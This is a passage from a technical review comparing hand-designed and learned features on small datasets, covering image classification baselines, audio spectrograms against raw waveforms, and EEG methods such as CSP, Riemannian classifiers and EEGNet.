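With weight sharing, every patch of one picture is compared with every patch of the other, regardless of position, whereas a separate kernel at each position compares only patches in the same place.

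*Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) compared a 14-layer version with a 34-layer ResNet on random subsets of CIFAR-10.

| Training pictures in total | ResNet | Convolutional tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| 40 | 19.5% | 21.3% |
| 160 | 28.3% | 30.5% |
| 320 | 33.2% | 36.6% |
| 640 | 41.7% | 42.6% |
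| 1,280 | 49.1% | 48.9% |

The kernel was better by at most 3.4 points with up to 640 pictures, and level with 1,280. Its use is limited to small sets because the program must compare every pair of training pictures, about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 pictures and 1.25 billion for all of CIFAR-10. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) describes a program fast enough for the full dataset, where the kernel was 6% less accurate than the corresponding ordinary network.

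The small lead over the ResNet is weak evidence that fixed similarities are better. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) tested another family of fixed convolutional kernels on the same kind of subsets, and they clearly beat the tangent kernel. A trained network with the same architecture did much worse than both kernels without batch normalisation, but beat both with it. Batch normalisation rescales each map to a standard average and spread during training.

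### The baselines were badly tuned

A comparison between a new method and a standard network is fair only if the standard network also has good training settings. The two settings that matter most here are the learning rate and weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, which makes it harder for the network to fit chance patterns in a small training set.

Oyallon and colleagues trained both their hybrid and their Wide ResNet with settings that other researchers had developed for the full 50,000 photographs, except that they trained for longer and used smaller batches for the smallest subset. The same settings may not suit both networks, or a training set a hundred times smaller, so the comparison may be less even-handed than it seems.

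To measure how much tuning matters, Brigato and colleagues trained the same type of Wide ResNet on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs with up to eight learning rates and eight strengths of weight decay. They tested it on ciFAIR-10, a version of the test set in which new pictures replace the 3.3% that duplicated training pictures. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 58%, or from 40% to 58% without the two lowest learning rates, which were clearly too small. A typical default learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001 gave about 46%. Accuracy was highest with both at about 0.007, so far stronger weight decay than usual worked best on this small training set.

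The 58% is a somewhat optimistic estimate of what a user could achieve, because it is the best of many results on the test set. For their main benchmark, Brigato and colleagues chose the settings without using the test images. They set aside about 40% of each small training set, tried 100 or 250 combinations of settings, and retrained on the whole set with the best one. They tuned eight specialised methods for small datasets in the same way. The table shows the standard network, the scattering hybrid and the most successful specialised method.

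| Dataset | Training pictures per class | Standard network, tuned | Scattering hybrid | Harmonic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ciFAIR-10 (everyday objects) | 50 | 58.2% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 30 | 71.4% | 52.5% | 72.3% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 50 | 90.3% | 91.2% | 92.1% |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 80 | 67.2% | 59.6% | 70.4% |
| CLaMM (medieval handwriting) | 50 | 75.3% | 65.7% | 74.6% |
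| ImageNet subset | 50 | 45.0% | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| Average | | 67.9% | 60.3% | 68.7% |

The other specialised methods averaged at most 64.9%, so the tuned standard network beat all but one. On 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, the scattering hybrid scored 54.2%, close to the 54.7% that Oyallon and colleagues had reported. The standard network scored almost 12 points more than in their experiment, so the hybrid trailed it by four points instead of leading by eight.

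The tangent kernel scored 42.6% when trained on 640 photographs, about 15 points less than the tuned network trained on 500. The two test sets differ slightly, but the network's, ciFAIR-10, is the harder one.

In *Image Classification With Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) repeated the benchmark without ImageNet and increased the number of specialised methods to ten. They used three subsets of every dataset except the birds, because a single random subset can be unusually easy or hard. The standard network averaged 57.7% with default settings and 70.2% after tuning. The harmonic network, at 74.0%, was again the only method that clearly beat the tuned standard network. Tuning therefore added about 12 points, three times as much as the best specialised design added to a tuned network. Newer methods, up to 2021, did no better than older ones, and Brigato and colleagues blame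 comparisons with weak baselines for the impression of steady progress.

The winner, a harmonic network, does contain hand-designed features. It filters its input with fixed cosine patterns, similar to those used in image compression, and learns how to combine the results. Nine such patterns are enough to build any 3×3 kernel, so a network that uses all nine can still learn any of these kernels, and the benefit probably comes from making good ones easier to find. The scattering hybrid is more restrictive because its learned layers only receive the information that remains after the wavelet filtering and averaging. That may be why it did so badly on birds, where species can differ in small details.

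### How far the objection reaches

Some results favour wavelets even over tuned networks. STL-10 has larger photographs than CIFAR-10, and researchers train on 1,000 at a time. Oyallon and colleagues' hybrid scored 76.0% with the same settings throughout, against 70.1% for the best earlier network trained only on labelled pictures. Its developers had used another 4,000 labelled pictures to choose that network's settings. The network was an older design, though, so its architecture may explain part of the gap.

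The benchmarks also start at 30 pictures per class. With ten per class, the fixed-wavelet hybrid of 2021 still led the Wide ResNet by 4.4 points, but nobody in these studies tuned both networks thoroughly at that size. Tuning is harder with so few pictures, because setting aside 40% to compare settings leaves six per class for training and four for validation. Fixed wavelets led by 15 points on textures, but tuning alone gained almost that much on average in the 2022 benchmark, so that comparison also needs to be checked with both networks tuned.

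Where pretraining is possible, it can still work better than training from scratch. In the 2022 study, a network pretrained on ImageNet beat the best method without pretraining by about six points on skin lesions and by two points on satellite images, even though it could use only three of the 13 satellite bands. It was two points worse on medieval handwriting.

### Adding rotation to the architecture

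Wavelets and cosine patterns build in knowledge about what to measure. Designers can also build in a symmetry besides translation, such as rotation, and let the network learn its kernels. A rotation-equivariant network applies every learned kernel in several orientations as well as at every position, so learning to recognise a pattern in one orientation also lets it recognise the pattern in the others.

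Marysia Winkels and Taco Cohen tried this in 2018 on lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. An earlier program had marked suspicious spots in three-dimensional CT scans, and the network had to separate real nodules from false alarms. A cube fits back into its own outline in 24 orientations, or 48 with mirror images, and their networks shared each kernel across a set of these. They reported that the rotation-equivariant network scored close to an ordinary one trained on about ten times as many examples. The two had similar numbers of parameters, and the ordinary network also trained on altered copies of the scans.

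A nodule has no natural upright position, so the assumption fits this task unusually well. The rotation-equivariant ConvNeXt described earlier also gained most on the smallest datasets, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to lung scans. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a tenfold reduction in training data depends on how well the ordinary network was trained. Brigato and colleagues tried one method of this kind for the 2022 benchmark but left it out after its published code gave very poor results, so the benchmark doesn't provide a check.

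## Music and speech: raw waveforms against spectrograms

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, or samples, often 16,000 for every second of sound. Many audio networks take a log-mel spectrogram as input instead of these samples. A fixed program computes the spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other, and the network processes it much like a photograph. Such a network may learn all its kernels from data, but it still relies on a spectrogram that people designed.

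### How a log-mel spectrogram is made

*Au-M-ol* (2026) describes the settings below, which come from Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. Each step copies a feature of human hearing.

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping windows, 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart. Listeners hear fast vibrations as a tone and slower changes as separate events, so the program measures tones within a window and events from one window to the next.
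2. Use a Fourier transform to calculate how strong each frequency is in each window, and square the strengths. This discards the phase, which is the point in its cycle at which each wave starts. The inner ear also separates sounds by frequency, and listeners notice phase much less.
3. Add up the energy in 80 overlapping bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Listeners tell low frequencies apart more finely.
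4. Take the logarithm. Listeners judge loudness roughly by ratios, so doubling the energy should make the same difference to a quiet sound as to a loud one.

*Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026) condenses this to

$$m=\log\left(M\,|\text{STFT}(a)|^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the recording, STFT stands for the first two steps and the matrix $M$ adds up the bands. The bands are evenly spaced on the mel scale, which a common formula defines as

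$$\text{mel}(f)=2595\,\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

For 1,000 Hz, this gives 2595 × log₁₀(2.43) ≈ 1,000 mels. Going from 100 to 200 Hz adds 133 mels, but going from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz adds only 24.

With Whisper's settings, a spectrogram reduces 30 seconds of sound from 480,000 samples to 80 × 3,000 = 240,000 numbers. The reduction can be larger at the higher sampling rates common in music. In an example from *UniSRCodec* (2026), the spectrogram has a quarter as many numbers as the waveform.

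The knowledge behind these steps is not entirely secure. Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, point out that researchers have revised the mel scale several times and could not replicate the listening experiments behind it. Cube roots and tenth roots have worked better than the logarithm for some tasks. However, mel bands have the stability under small deformations that Mallat built into the scattering transform, although nobody designed them for this.

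### Whether the picture suits convolution

Shifting a spectrogram in time usually preserves its meaning, since a word is the same word half a second later. But shifting it in frequency often changes the meaning, because listeners tell vowels apart partly by which frequencies are strong, and moving the pattern upwards can turn one vowel into another.

Locality is also a poor fit along the frequency axis. A note consists of a lowest frequency and its multiples, the harmonics. For a note at 220 Hz, the first three lie at 220, 440 and 660 Hz, or about 310, 550 and 750 mels. In a picture with 96 bands up to 8,000 Hz, they are eight and then seven bands apart, so a 3×3 kernel covers only one of them at a time. If the note rises by an octave, the first gap grows from eight bands to nearly 13. The higher note is therefore not a shifted copy of the lower one, as weight sharing assumes, but a stretched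 one. (On a purely logarithmic frequency scale, it would be an exact copy.)

One remedy is to stack each frequency and its multiples on top of each other, like the three colours of a photograph, so that a small kernel covers them all. Won, Ferraro and colleagues tested such a network, Harmonic CNN, on three music collections in *Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models* (2020). It scored within half a percentage point of a plain network with 3×3 kernels on all three. Several layers of small kernels with pooling between them can evidently combine distant harmonics.

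A waveform has only a time axis, so it avoids the problem with frequency shifts. But the samples of a steady tone differ with the phase at which a window starts, and a network has to learn to ignore this difference. *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms* (2017) lists this among the reasons why earlier waveform networks performed worse than networks trained on spectrograms. The earlier waveform networks also had too few layers, and their designers had found no nonlinear step that could replace the logarithm.

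### Tagging a million songs

Pons, Nieto and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end learning for music audio tagging at scale*, compared raw waveforms with spectrograms as inputs for music tagging, in which a program predicts labels such as "jazz", "female vocals" or "sad". They used two networks with opposite design philosophies.

The waveform network is designed with as few assumptions about music as possible. It begins with seven convolutional layers whose kernels cover only three neighbouring values. The spectrogram network has a single first layer, with kernel shapes based on musical knowledge. Tall kernels cover 38 or 86 of the 96 mel bands to capture the tone colour of an instrument. The network then keeps only the strongest response across all pitches, so it can detect the same tone colour at any pitch. Long kernels follow the overall energy for up to 165 time steps to capture rhythm.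 The remaining layers are the same in both networks, and each network has between five and six million parameters.

Pons and colleagues used two public collections and a private one from the music service Pandora. The private collection has 1.2 million songs, with 139 labels from human experts. They kept 200,000 of these songs for validation and testing, and put each artist's songs in only one set so that the networks could not score well by recognising a singer from the training songs. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a program ranks songs that have a label above songs that do not. Scores are comparable only within a collection.

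| Collection | Training songs | Waveform | Spectrogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagnaTagATune | under 26,000 clips | 34.7% | 38.1% |
| Million Song Dataset | about 200,000 clips | 28.5% | 31.2% |
| Private | 100,000 | 52.8% | 52.7% |
| Private | 500,000 | 56.4% | 58.2% |
| Private | 1,000,000 | 61.2% | 59.9% |

Networks given spectrograms performed better on both public collections, but networks given raw waveforms performed better when trained on a million songs. One of the public collections, the Million Song Dataset, has only about 240,000 clips with usable labels, despite its name. Pons and colleagues concluded that musical knowledge helps when data are scarce but restricts what a network can learn when data are plentiful.

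The results do not shift steadily toward the waveform network as the training set grows. With 100,000 private songs, the two networks are nearly tied, and the waveform network is slightly ahead on two of Pons and colleagues' three measures. The spectrogram network has a clear lead at 500,000 songs and loses that lead at a million. The waveform network also did worse on the Million Song Dataset than other waveform networks of similar design. Pons and colleagues suggest this may be because those networks averaged ten predictions per song, while theirs averaged two.

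They also tested a system that feeds hand-designed measurements of timbre, rhythm and harmony to a set of decision trees. It scored 54.3%, better than either network trained on 100,000 songs. They took this as confirmation that deep networks need large datasets to clearly beat designed features. But the trees were trained on the full collection, about ten times as many songs, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better when both have 100,000.

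The two networks are also hard to compare because they differ in their kernels as well as their input. The later study by Won and colleagues helps to separate these two effects. It includes Musicnn, which has the same kind of tall and long kernels, and a plain network with 3×3 kernels on a mel spectrogram. Both versions below use 128 mel bands.

| Network | Input | MagnaTagATune | Million Song Dataset | MTG-Jamendo |
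|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicnn, musical kernel shapes | Spectrogram | 45.5% | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| Three-sample kernels, improved version | Waveform | 45.2% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
| Plain 3×3 kernels | Spectrogram | 45.9% | 32.5% | 29.8% |

The waveform network performs about as well as Musicnn, but the plain spectrogram network beats both on every collection. The hand-chosen kernel shapes probably hurt Pons and colleagues' spectrogram network more than the spectrogram input did. Won and colleagues had at most about 200,000 training songs, so it is unclear whether a plain spectrogram network would have kept its lead with a million.

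### Two thousand hours of speech

In speech recognition, raw waveforms caught up with spectrograms earlier. Sainath, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs*, trained recognisers on more than 2,000 hours of speech. Their network combined convolutions over time and frequency with recurrent layers, which carry information forward from earlier in the recording. It performed as well on the raw waveform as on log-mel features, unlike earlier waveform models. Giving the network both inputs cut the word error rate by a relative 3% compared with log-mel alone, equivalent to a drop from 10% to 9.7%, so the waveform contained a little useful information that the spectrogram had lost.

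According to Zeghidour and colleagues, even this network's first kernels began as gammatone filters, which people designed to imitate the inner ear.

Other networks have learned something similar. In *Convolutional neural networks for acoustic modeling of raw time signal in LVCSR*, Golik, Tüske and colleagues (2015) showed from the weights of a fully connected network trained on raw speech that it had learned to split the signal into frequencies over short windows of time. A designed filter bank applies the same filters to every window, so a convolutional layer is the natural way to learn one.

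*Feature Learning with Raw-Waveform CLDNNs for Voice Activity Detection* reports that learning from the waveform works better than using log-mel features for detecting whether anyone is speaking, especially in noise. This task is much simpler than recognising words, and a feature designed for hearing in general may not be the best one for it.

### Learning the front end

A learnable front end is a compromise between the two inputs. It keeps the steps of the log-mel spectrogram but lets training adjust their settings. In LEAF, the best-known example, each band has a filter of the form

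$$\varphi(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\;e^{2\pi i\eta t}\;e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This is a wave of frequency $\eta$ that fades out on both sides over a width $\sigma$. Training sets $\eta$ and $\sigma$, starting from values that reproduce the mel bands. A third number per band controls how long LEAF averages the energy $E$. Four more control a replacement for the logarithm, called per-channel energy normalisation:

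$$\left(\frac{E}{(\epsilon+\bar E)^{\alpha}}+\delta\right)^{r}-\delta^{r}$$

Here $\bar E$ is a running average of the band's recent energy, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\alpha=1$, a steady hum gives about the same value whether it is loud or soft, while a sudden sound gives a higher one. A front end with 64 bands and seven parameters per band has only 448 parameters.

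Zeghidour and colleagues tested LEAF on eight tasks, from bird song to emotion in speech. It averaged 76.9%, compared with 73.9% for log-mel. Most of the gain came from replacing the logarithm in the last step, which raised the fixed mel bands to 76.4%. Learning the filters and the averaging as well added between 0 and 0.9 points, depending on the type of compression. When training could change every value of each filter, instead of just two numbers per filter, the filters became spiky and prone to overfitting. A front end from earlier work with unconstrained filters averaged 72.9%, below log-mel.

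Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022), in *EfficientLEAF*, could not confirm even this advantage. They compared LEAF with a fixed mel filterbank on six tasks, lowering the learning rate as training progressed, which improved every front end. LEAF was six points better at identifying languages, but this lead depended on the data split, since the fixed filterbank did better on the validation recordings. LEAF was nine points worse at recognising emotions and half a point worse on average over the six tasks, and it was more than 300 times slower.

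LEAF's filters stay close to their mel starting values, which Zeghidour and colleagues took as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point. To test this interpretation, Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (*Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, 2023) started the filters in four ways, two of them based on hearing (mel and the similar Bark scale), and measured, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, how far each set moved.

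| Starting filters | Movement, speech detection | Score, speech detection | Movement, bird species | Accuracy, bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.840 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.846 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.858 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.759 | 0.51 | 71.5% |
| Ordinary log-mel, nothing learned | – | 0.881 | – | 69.7% |

(The speech detection score is the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) Each of the four sets of filters largely kept its starting arrangement, except that the random filters moved towards even spacing on the bird task. The random start still gave the lowest score of the four on both tasks. If training could find the best filters, all four sets should have ended up alike, so the lack of movement looks like a failure of training. It is no evidence that mel bands are ideal, because evenly spaced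 filters, which ignore what is known about hearing, did best among the learnable ones. The failure also looks hard to fix. When Schlüter and Gutenbrunner raised the front end's learning rate, some of its settings converged but accuracy fell.

*What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* (2024) found that training on three speech tasks changed only the front end's compression step. Retraining this step on a small amount of noisy speech was enough to adapt a front end trained on clean speech. *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (2025) builds on this finding by fixing the filters and learning only the compression.

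In *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022), LEAF tied with log-mel when trained on labels, but scored 14 percentage points higher when the network first learned from unlabelled sound and a linear classifier then used its features.

### Inputs in 2025 and 2026

Log-mel spectrograms remain common in new models. LFM2-Audio, a small speech model described in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), uses 128 mel bands with the same window and step lengths as Whisper. Thinking Machines' Inkling receives mel energies rounded to a few levels. *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems* (2026), a review of music recommendation research, found that only one of the papers it selected used raw audio.

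Google's Gemma 4 family uses both spectrograms and raw waveforms. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the two smallest models pass mel features through a separate audio network, or encoder, with 305 million parameters. The 12-billion-parameter model cuts the waveform into chunks of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, multiplies each by the same matrix and feeds the results straight into the language model, without an encoder. Using one matrix for every chunk is a crude form of weight sharing. Because the chunks do not overlap, a shifted sound produces the same pattern of outputs only if it moves by a whole number of chunks.

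Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, found that by the third layer, this model's internal values had a similarity of 0.95 to log-mel features, where 1 is a perfect match. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, found that a linear formula could recover almost nothing about pitch from the model's input layer, but 93% of its variation from the fourth layer. Individual speech sounds were easiest to recover around the eleventh. With enough data, a network can evidently learn to extract most of what the mel spectrogram contains, but doing so uses some of its layers and training.

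Self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also start from the waveform. They learn from unlabelled speech by predicting parts of it that are hidden during training. Harwath and colleagues compare such models on a benchmark, training a small recogniser on each model's features.

| Features | Wrong speech sounds | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 82.0% | 23.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 5.7% | 6.4% |
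| HuBERT Large | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B, first 12 layers | 11.1% | 9.6% |
| Inkling-Small, first 12 layers | 15.4% | 19.1% |

The large gap between log-mel and the other rows shows the value of pretraining, as on Caltech-101, but is little evidence that waveforms are a better input. In the log-mel row, only the small recogniser is learned, and no row shows HuBERT pretrained on spectrograms. The convolutional layers at the bottom of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also produce values that resemble log-mel features. Self-supervision has made the waveform a practical input, but has not shown that it is better than the spectrogram.

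Gemma's transcription results favour mel spectrograms over raw waveforms. Harwath and colleagues quote word error rates on GigaSpeech, a set of podcasts, online videos and audiobooks. The 12-billion-parameter model, which takes the raw waveform, gets 23.9% of words wrong, while the two smaller models, which take mel spectrograms, get 11.8% and 11.1% wrong. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model often replies that it hears no speech when given recordings of meetings. In Google's own translation tests, however, it does about as well as the better of the two smaller models. The smaller models also have a pretrained encoder, so the raw waveform may not be the cause of the larger model's transcription errors.

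Fan and colleagues removed the encoder but kept the mel spectrogram. Their model, Mel-LLM, got 7.1% of words wrong on public test sets, compared with 5.6% for a version with a pretrained encoder and 7.0% for one whose encoder started from random weights, so most of the pretrained encoder's advantage came from its pretraining. On Microsoft's internal recordings, the model without an encoder made 11% more errors than one with a pretrained encoder. Training it on ten times as much data cut the gap to 4%, but Fan and colleagues used the same score for the encoder model in both comparisons, so that model may not have had the extra data.

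## Brain recordings: few subjects and weak signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. A brain-computer interface uses these recordings to work out what a person intends, so that someone with severe paralysis can communicate or steer a robot. In a common version called motor imagery, the person imagines moving a hand or a foot. This weakens two brain rhythms, at about 8 to 12 and 18 to 26 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), over the area that controls movement. When the person imagines moving a hand, the rhythms weaken mainly on the opposite side of the head, so a classifier can tell left from right by where the weakening occurs.

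Each labelled example, or trial, takes several seconds of concentration, so datasets are small. A standard dataset from the fourth BCI Competition has nine people, 22 electrodes, four imagined movements and 288 training trials per person. The signal is also weak. Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, point out that sources unrelated to the task often affect the voltages more strongly than the sources of interest. Brain rhythms also vary a lot between people and even within one person. According to Lawhern, Solon and colleagues (2016), in *EEGNet*, a new user conventionally needs about 20 minutes of calibration. The labels are also uncertain, because they record the instruction, which may differ from what the person imagined.

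### Common spatial patterns

Current from one spot in the brain reaches electrodes all over the scalp, and currents from different spots add up. If $s$ lists the activity of the sources at one moment and $x$ the voltages, then approximately

$$x=As$$

where the matrix $A$ depends on the person's head and the position of the electrodes. Nobody knows $A$ in advance. Common spatial patterns (CSP), a method from the 1990s, looks for weighted sums of electrodes that undo the part of the mixing that matters for the task.

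1. Filter the recording to keep only the relevant rhythms. Chevallier, Carrara and colleagues (2024), in *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science*, keep 8 to 32 Hz. The filtered signal averages zero, so its variance measures the strength of the rhythm.
2. For each of two classes, compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of every electrode and a measure of how each pair of electrodes varies together.
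3. Find the electrode weights $v$ that maximise

$$J(v)=\frac{v^\top(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2)\,v}{v^\top(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)\,v}$$

4. Apply the best few sets of weights, usually two to six, to each trial. Pass the logarithm of each resulting variance to a linear classifier.

The quantity $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the variance of the weighted sum. If this variance is $r$ times as large in class 1 as in class 2, then $J=(r-1)/(r+1)$, so maximising $J$ also maximises $r$. A standard matrix calculation finds the best $v$ without iterative training.

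Suppose two electrodes record a mix of two sources, $s_1$ in the right half of the brain and $s_2$ in the left. The first electrode records $2s_1+s_2$ and the second records $s_1+2s_2$. When the person imagines moving the left hand, $s_1$ has a variance of 1 and $s_2$ has a variance of 4. For the right hand, the variances are swapped.

| Signal | Variance, left hand | Variance, right hand | Ratio, right to left |
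|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode 1 | 8 | 17 | 2.1 |
| Electrode 2 | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 2 × electrode 1 − electrode 2 | 9 | 36 | 4 |

CSP finds the weights 2 and −1. They cancel the second source and leave $3s_1$, which separates the two classes almost twice as well as the better electrode.

CSP therefore builds in the facts that sources add linearly and that imagined movement changes the strength of a rhythm. Its weights are learned from labelled trials, so it isn't purely hand-designed in the sense of the first section. But people chose everything else, including the use of variance, which leaves only a few sets of 22 weights to learn.

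The best frequencies differ between people, so filter-bank CSP repeats the calculation in several frequency bands. Lawhern and colleagues used nine bands, each 4 Hz wide, with four sets of weights per band, which gives 36 features for each two-way decision. Filter-bank CSP won the competition on the nine-person dataset.

### Distances between covariance matrices

Riemannian methods avoid the search for weights and compare whole covariance matrices, one for each trial. The distance between two of these, $P_1$ and $P_2$, is

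$$\delta(P_1,P_2)=\sqrt{\sum_i \ln^2\lambda_i}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $P_1^{-1}P_2$. Each is a variance ratio of the kind CSP looks for, so the distance combines the ratios for all the relevant electrode combinations. In the example, the ratios are 4 and 1/4, and the distance between the left-hand and right-hand matrices is √(1.39² + 1.39²) ≈ 1.96.

Before mixing, the two sources also have variance ratios of 4 and 1/4, so their distance is 1.96 as well. The distance stays the same under every reversible mixing $A$, because mixing turns each $P$ into $APA^\top$, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The ordinary distance, based on squared differences between matrix entries, is 4.2 for the sources and 12.7 for the electrodes. A Riemannian classifier therefore doesn't need to learn how the head mixes the signals or be given that information.

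*Using Riemannian geometry for SSVEP-based Brain Computer Interface* (Kalunga, 2015) lists electronic, electrical and biological variability among the disturbances that the Riemannian approach reduces. However, the distances between trials are invariant only if a change affects all the trials in the same way. If the electrode cap sits differently on the second day, the distances between trials from the two days change.

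Averaging matrices requires the same geometry. The Riemannian mean of several matrices is the matrix with the smallest sum of squared Riemannian distances to them. For source variances of (1, 4) and (4, 1), the Riemannian mean is (2, 2), while the ordinary average is inflated to (2.5, 2.5). *A New Generation of Brain-Computer Interface Based on Riemannian Geometry* (2013) describes the simplest classifier of this kind, which computes a mean for each class and assigns a new trial to the class with the nearest mean.

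A second variant takes a matrix logarithm of each trial's covariance matrix relative to the overall mean. This flattens the curved space of covariance matrices near the mean, so an ordinary linear classifier can be used. With $n$ electrodes, the classifier receives $n(n+1)/2$ features, or 253 for 22 electrodes. These features are computed without any weights learned from labels, so they are closer to hand-designed features than CSP's are.

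### The same steps as network layers

Schirrmeister and colleagues arranged each EEG trial as a table, with a row for every electrode and a column for every time step, and used convolution only along the time axis. Fast EEG rhythms occur within slower ones, so small patterns combine into larger ones over time. The researchers decided against flattening the scalp into a picture, as some earlier networks had done with maps of spectral power, because each source affects the whole scalp and there is no obvious hierarchy of this kind in space.

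Their shallow network follows filter-bank CSP almost step by step. EEGNet, a much smaller network from the US Army Research Laboratory, also borrows from that method.

| Step | Filter-bank CSP | Shallow network | EEGNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate frequencies | Fixed filters | Learned kernels along time | Learned kernels along time |
| Combine electrodes | Weights from covariance matrices | Learned weights for all electrodes | Learned weights for all electrodes, separate for each time kernel |
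| Measure strength | Variance, then logarithm | Square, average, then logarithm | General nonlinear function, then average |
| Classify | Separate classifier | Last layer | Last layer, after another convolution along time |

In both networks, training can adjust the frequency filters, the electrode weights and the classifier together. The step that weights the electrodes is called a convolution, but its kernel covers all electrodes at once and cannot slide, so it has neither locality nor weight sharing across the scalp.

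EEGNet saves parameters in this step because each set of electrode weights belongs to only one time kernel, while each set in the shallow network has separate values for every time kernel. For the competition recordings, the smaller version of EEGNet has four time kernels with two sets of 22 weights each, or 176 electrode weights in all. The whole network has 796 parameters, compared with 40,644 for the shallow network and 152,219 for a deeper one that Schirrmeister and colleagues based on computer vision.

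Schirrmeister and colleagues compared their networks with filter-bank CSP on the competition recordings and on their own High-Gamma dataset, which has about 880 training trials per person. A star marks a statistically significant difference from filter-bank CSP.

| Recordings | Frequencies | Filter-bank CSP | Shallow | Deep | Residual, 31 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | All | 68.0% | 73.7%* | 70.9% | 67.7% |
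| Competition | Above 4 Hz | 67.8% | 71.9% | 70.1% | 60.8%* |
| High-Gamma | All | 91.2% | 89.3% | 92.5% | 88.9%* |
| High-Gamma | Above 4 Hz | 90.9% | 93.9%* | 91.4% | 89.8% |

The shallow and deep networks did about as well as filter-bank CSP or slightly better. Their lead did not grow with three times as many trials, although accuracy of 91% left less room for improvement. The residual network, the design closest to the best image classifiers of the time, never did better than filter-bank CSP.

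The rows above 4 Hz are a check for whether the networks used eye movements as a shortcut. People may move their eyes differently for different movements, and eye movements produce strong voltages, mostly at low frequencies. Removing these frequencies reduced the shallow network's lead on the competition recordings from 5.7 to 4.1 points, so most of the lead doesn't depend on them. Schirrmeister and colleagues also altered the strength of individual frequencies in the input and recorded how the deep network's predictions changed. The strongest effects were in frequency bands that researchers already associated with movement, so the network had apparently learned much the same features that CSP uses.

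Matching CSP took considerable effort. Schirrmeister and colleagues cut each trial into 625 overlapping windows, which gave the networks many more training examples, although these were very similar. Without three recent improvements (batch normalisation, dropout and a smoother nonlinear function), the deep network was significantly worse than filter-bank CSP. The shallow network, whose design included more knowledge about EEG, was less sensitive to their removal. On the competition recordings, training the networks took 15 to 25 minutes per person, compared with 33 seconds for filter-bank CSP.

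Lawhern and colleagues got similar results on imagined movement when they trained on only half of each person's trials and used no overlapping windows. The larger version of EEGNet and the shallow network did about as well as filter-bank CSP, but the deep network did significantly worse.

"EEGNet: A Compact Convolutional Neural Network for EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces" also tested responses to events, which have a more regular shape. One of these is the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a rare or important stimulus. With about 2,000 trials per person, all the networks beat a Riemannian method on the P300, even on people who had not contributed to the training set. On brain responses to a computer's mistakes, with 340 trials per person, EEGNet beat the Riemannian method when it was trained and tested on the same person, but the Riemannian method beat every network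 on new people. That method had won a public contest on these recordings, so its design probably suited them unusually well.

### The MOABB benchmark

When a study uses only a few datasets, its choice of people, movements and preprocessing can favour one method. The Mother of All BCI Benchmarks (MOABB) is open-source software that runs many methods on many public datasets in the same way. Chevallier and colleagues used it to test 30 methods on 36 datasets: 14 with imagined movements, 15 with the P300 or similar responses, and seven with responses to flickering lights.

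They trained a separate classifier for each person and recording session, using five-fold cross-validation on the session's shuffled trials. This test is easier than real use, where all the training trials come before the test trials and the signal changes over time.

Chevallier and colleagues ran six networks, but only on recordings of imagined movement. The table gives the best average score in each group. The first two rows show the area under the ROC curve (guessing gives 50), and the last row shows accuracy.

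| Task | Datasets | Riemannian | CSP | Best network | EEGNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right hand | 10 | 82.1 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 72.1 |
| Right hand or feet | 9 | 90.1 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 80.5 |
| All movements | 6 | 72.7% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 54.9% |

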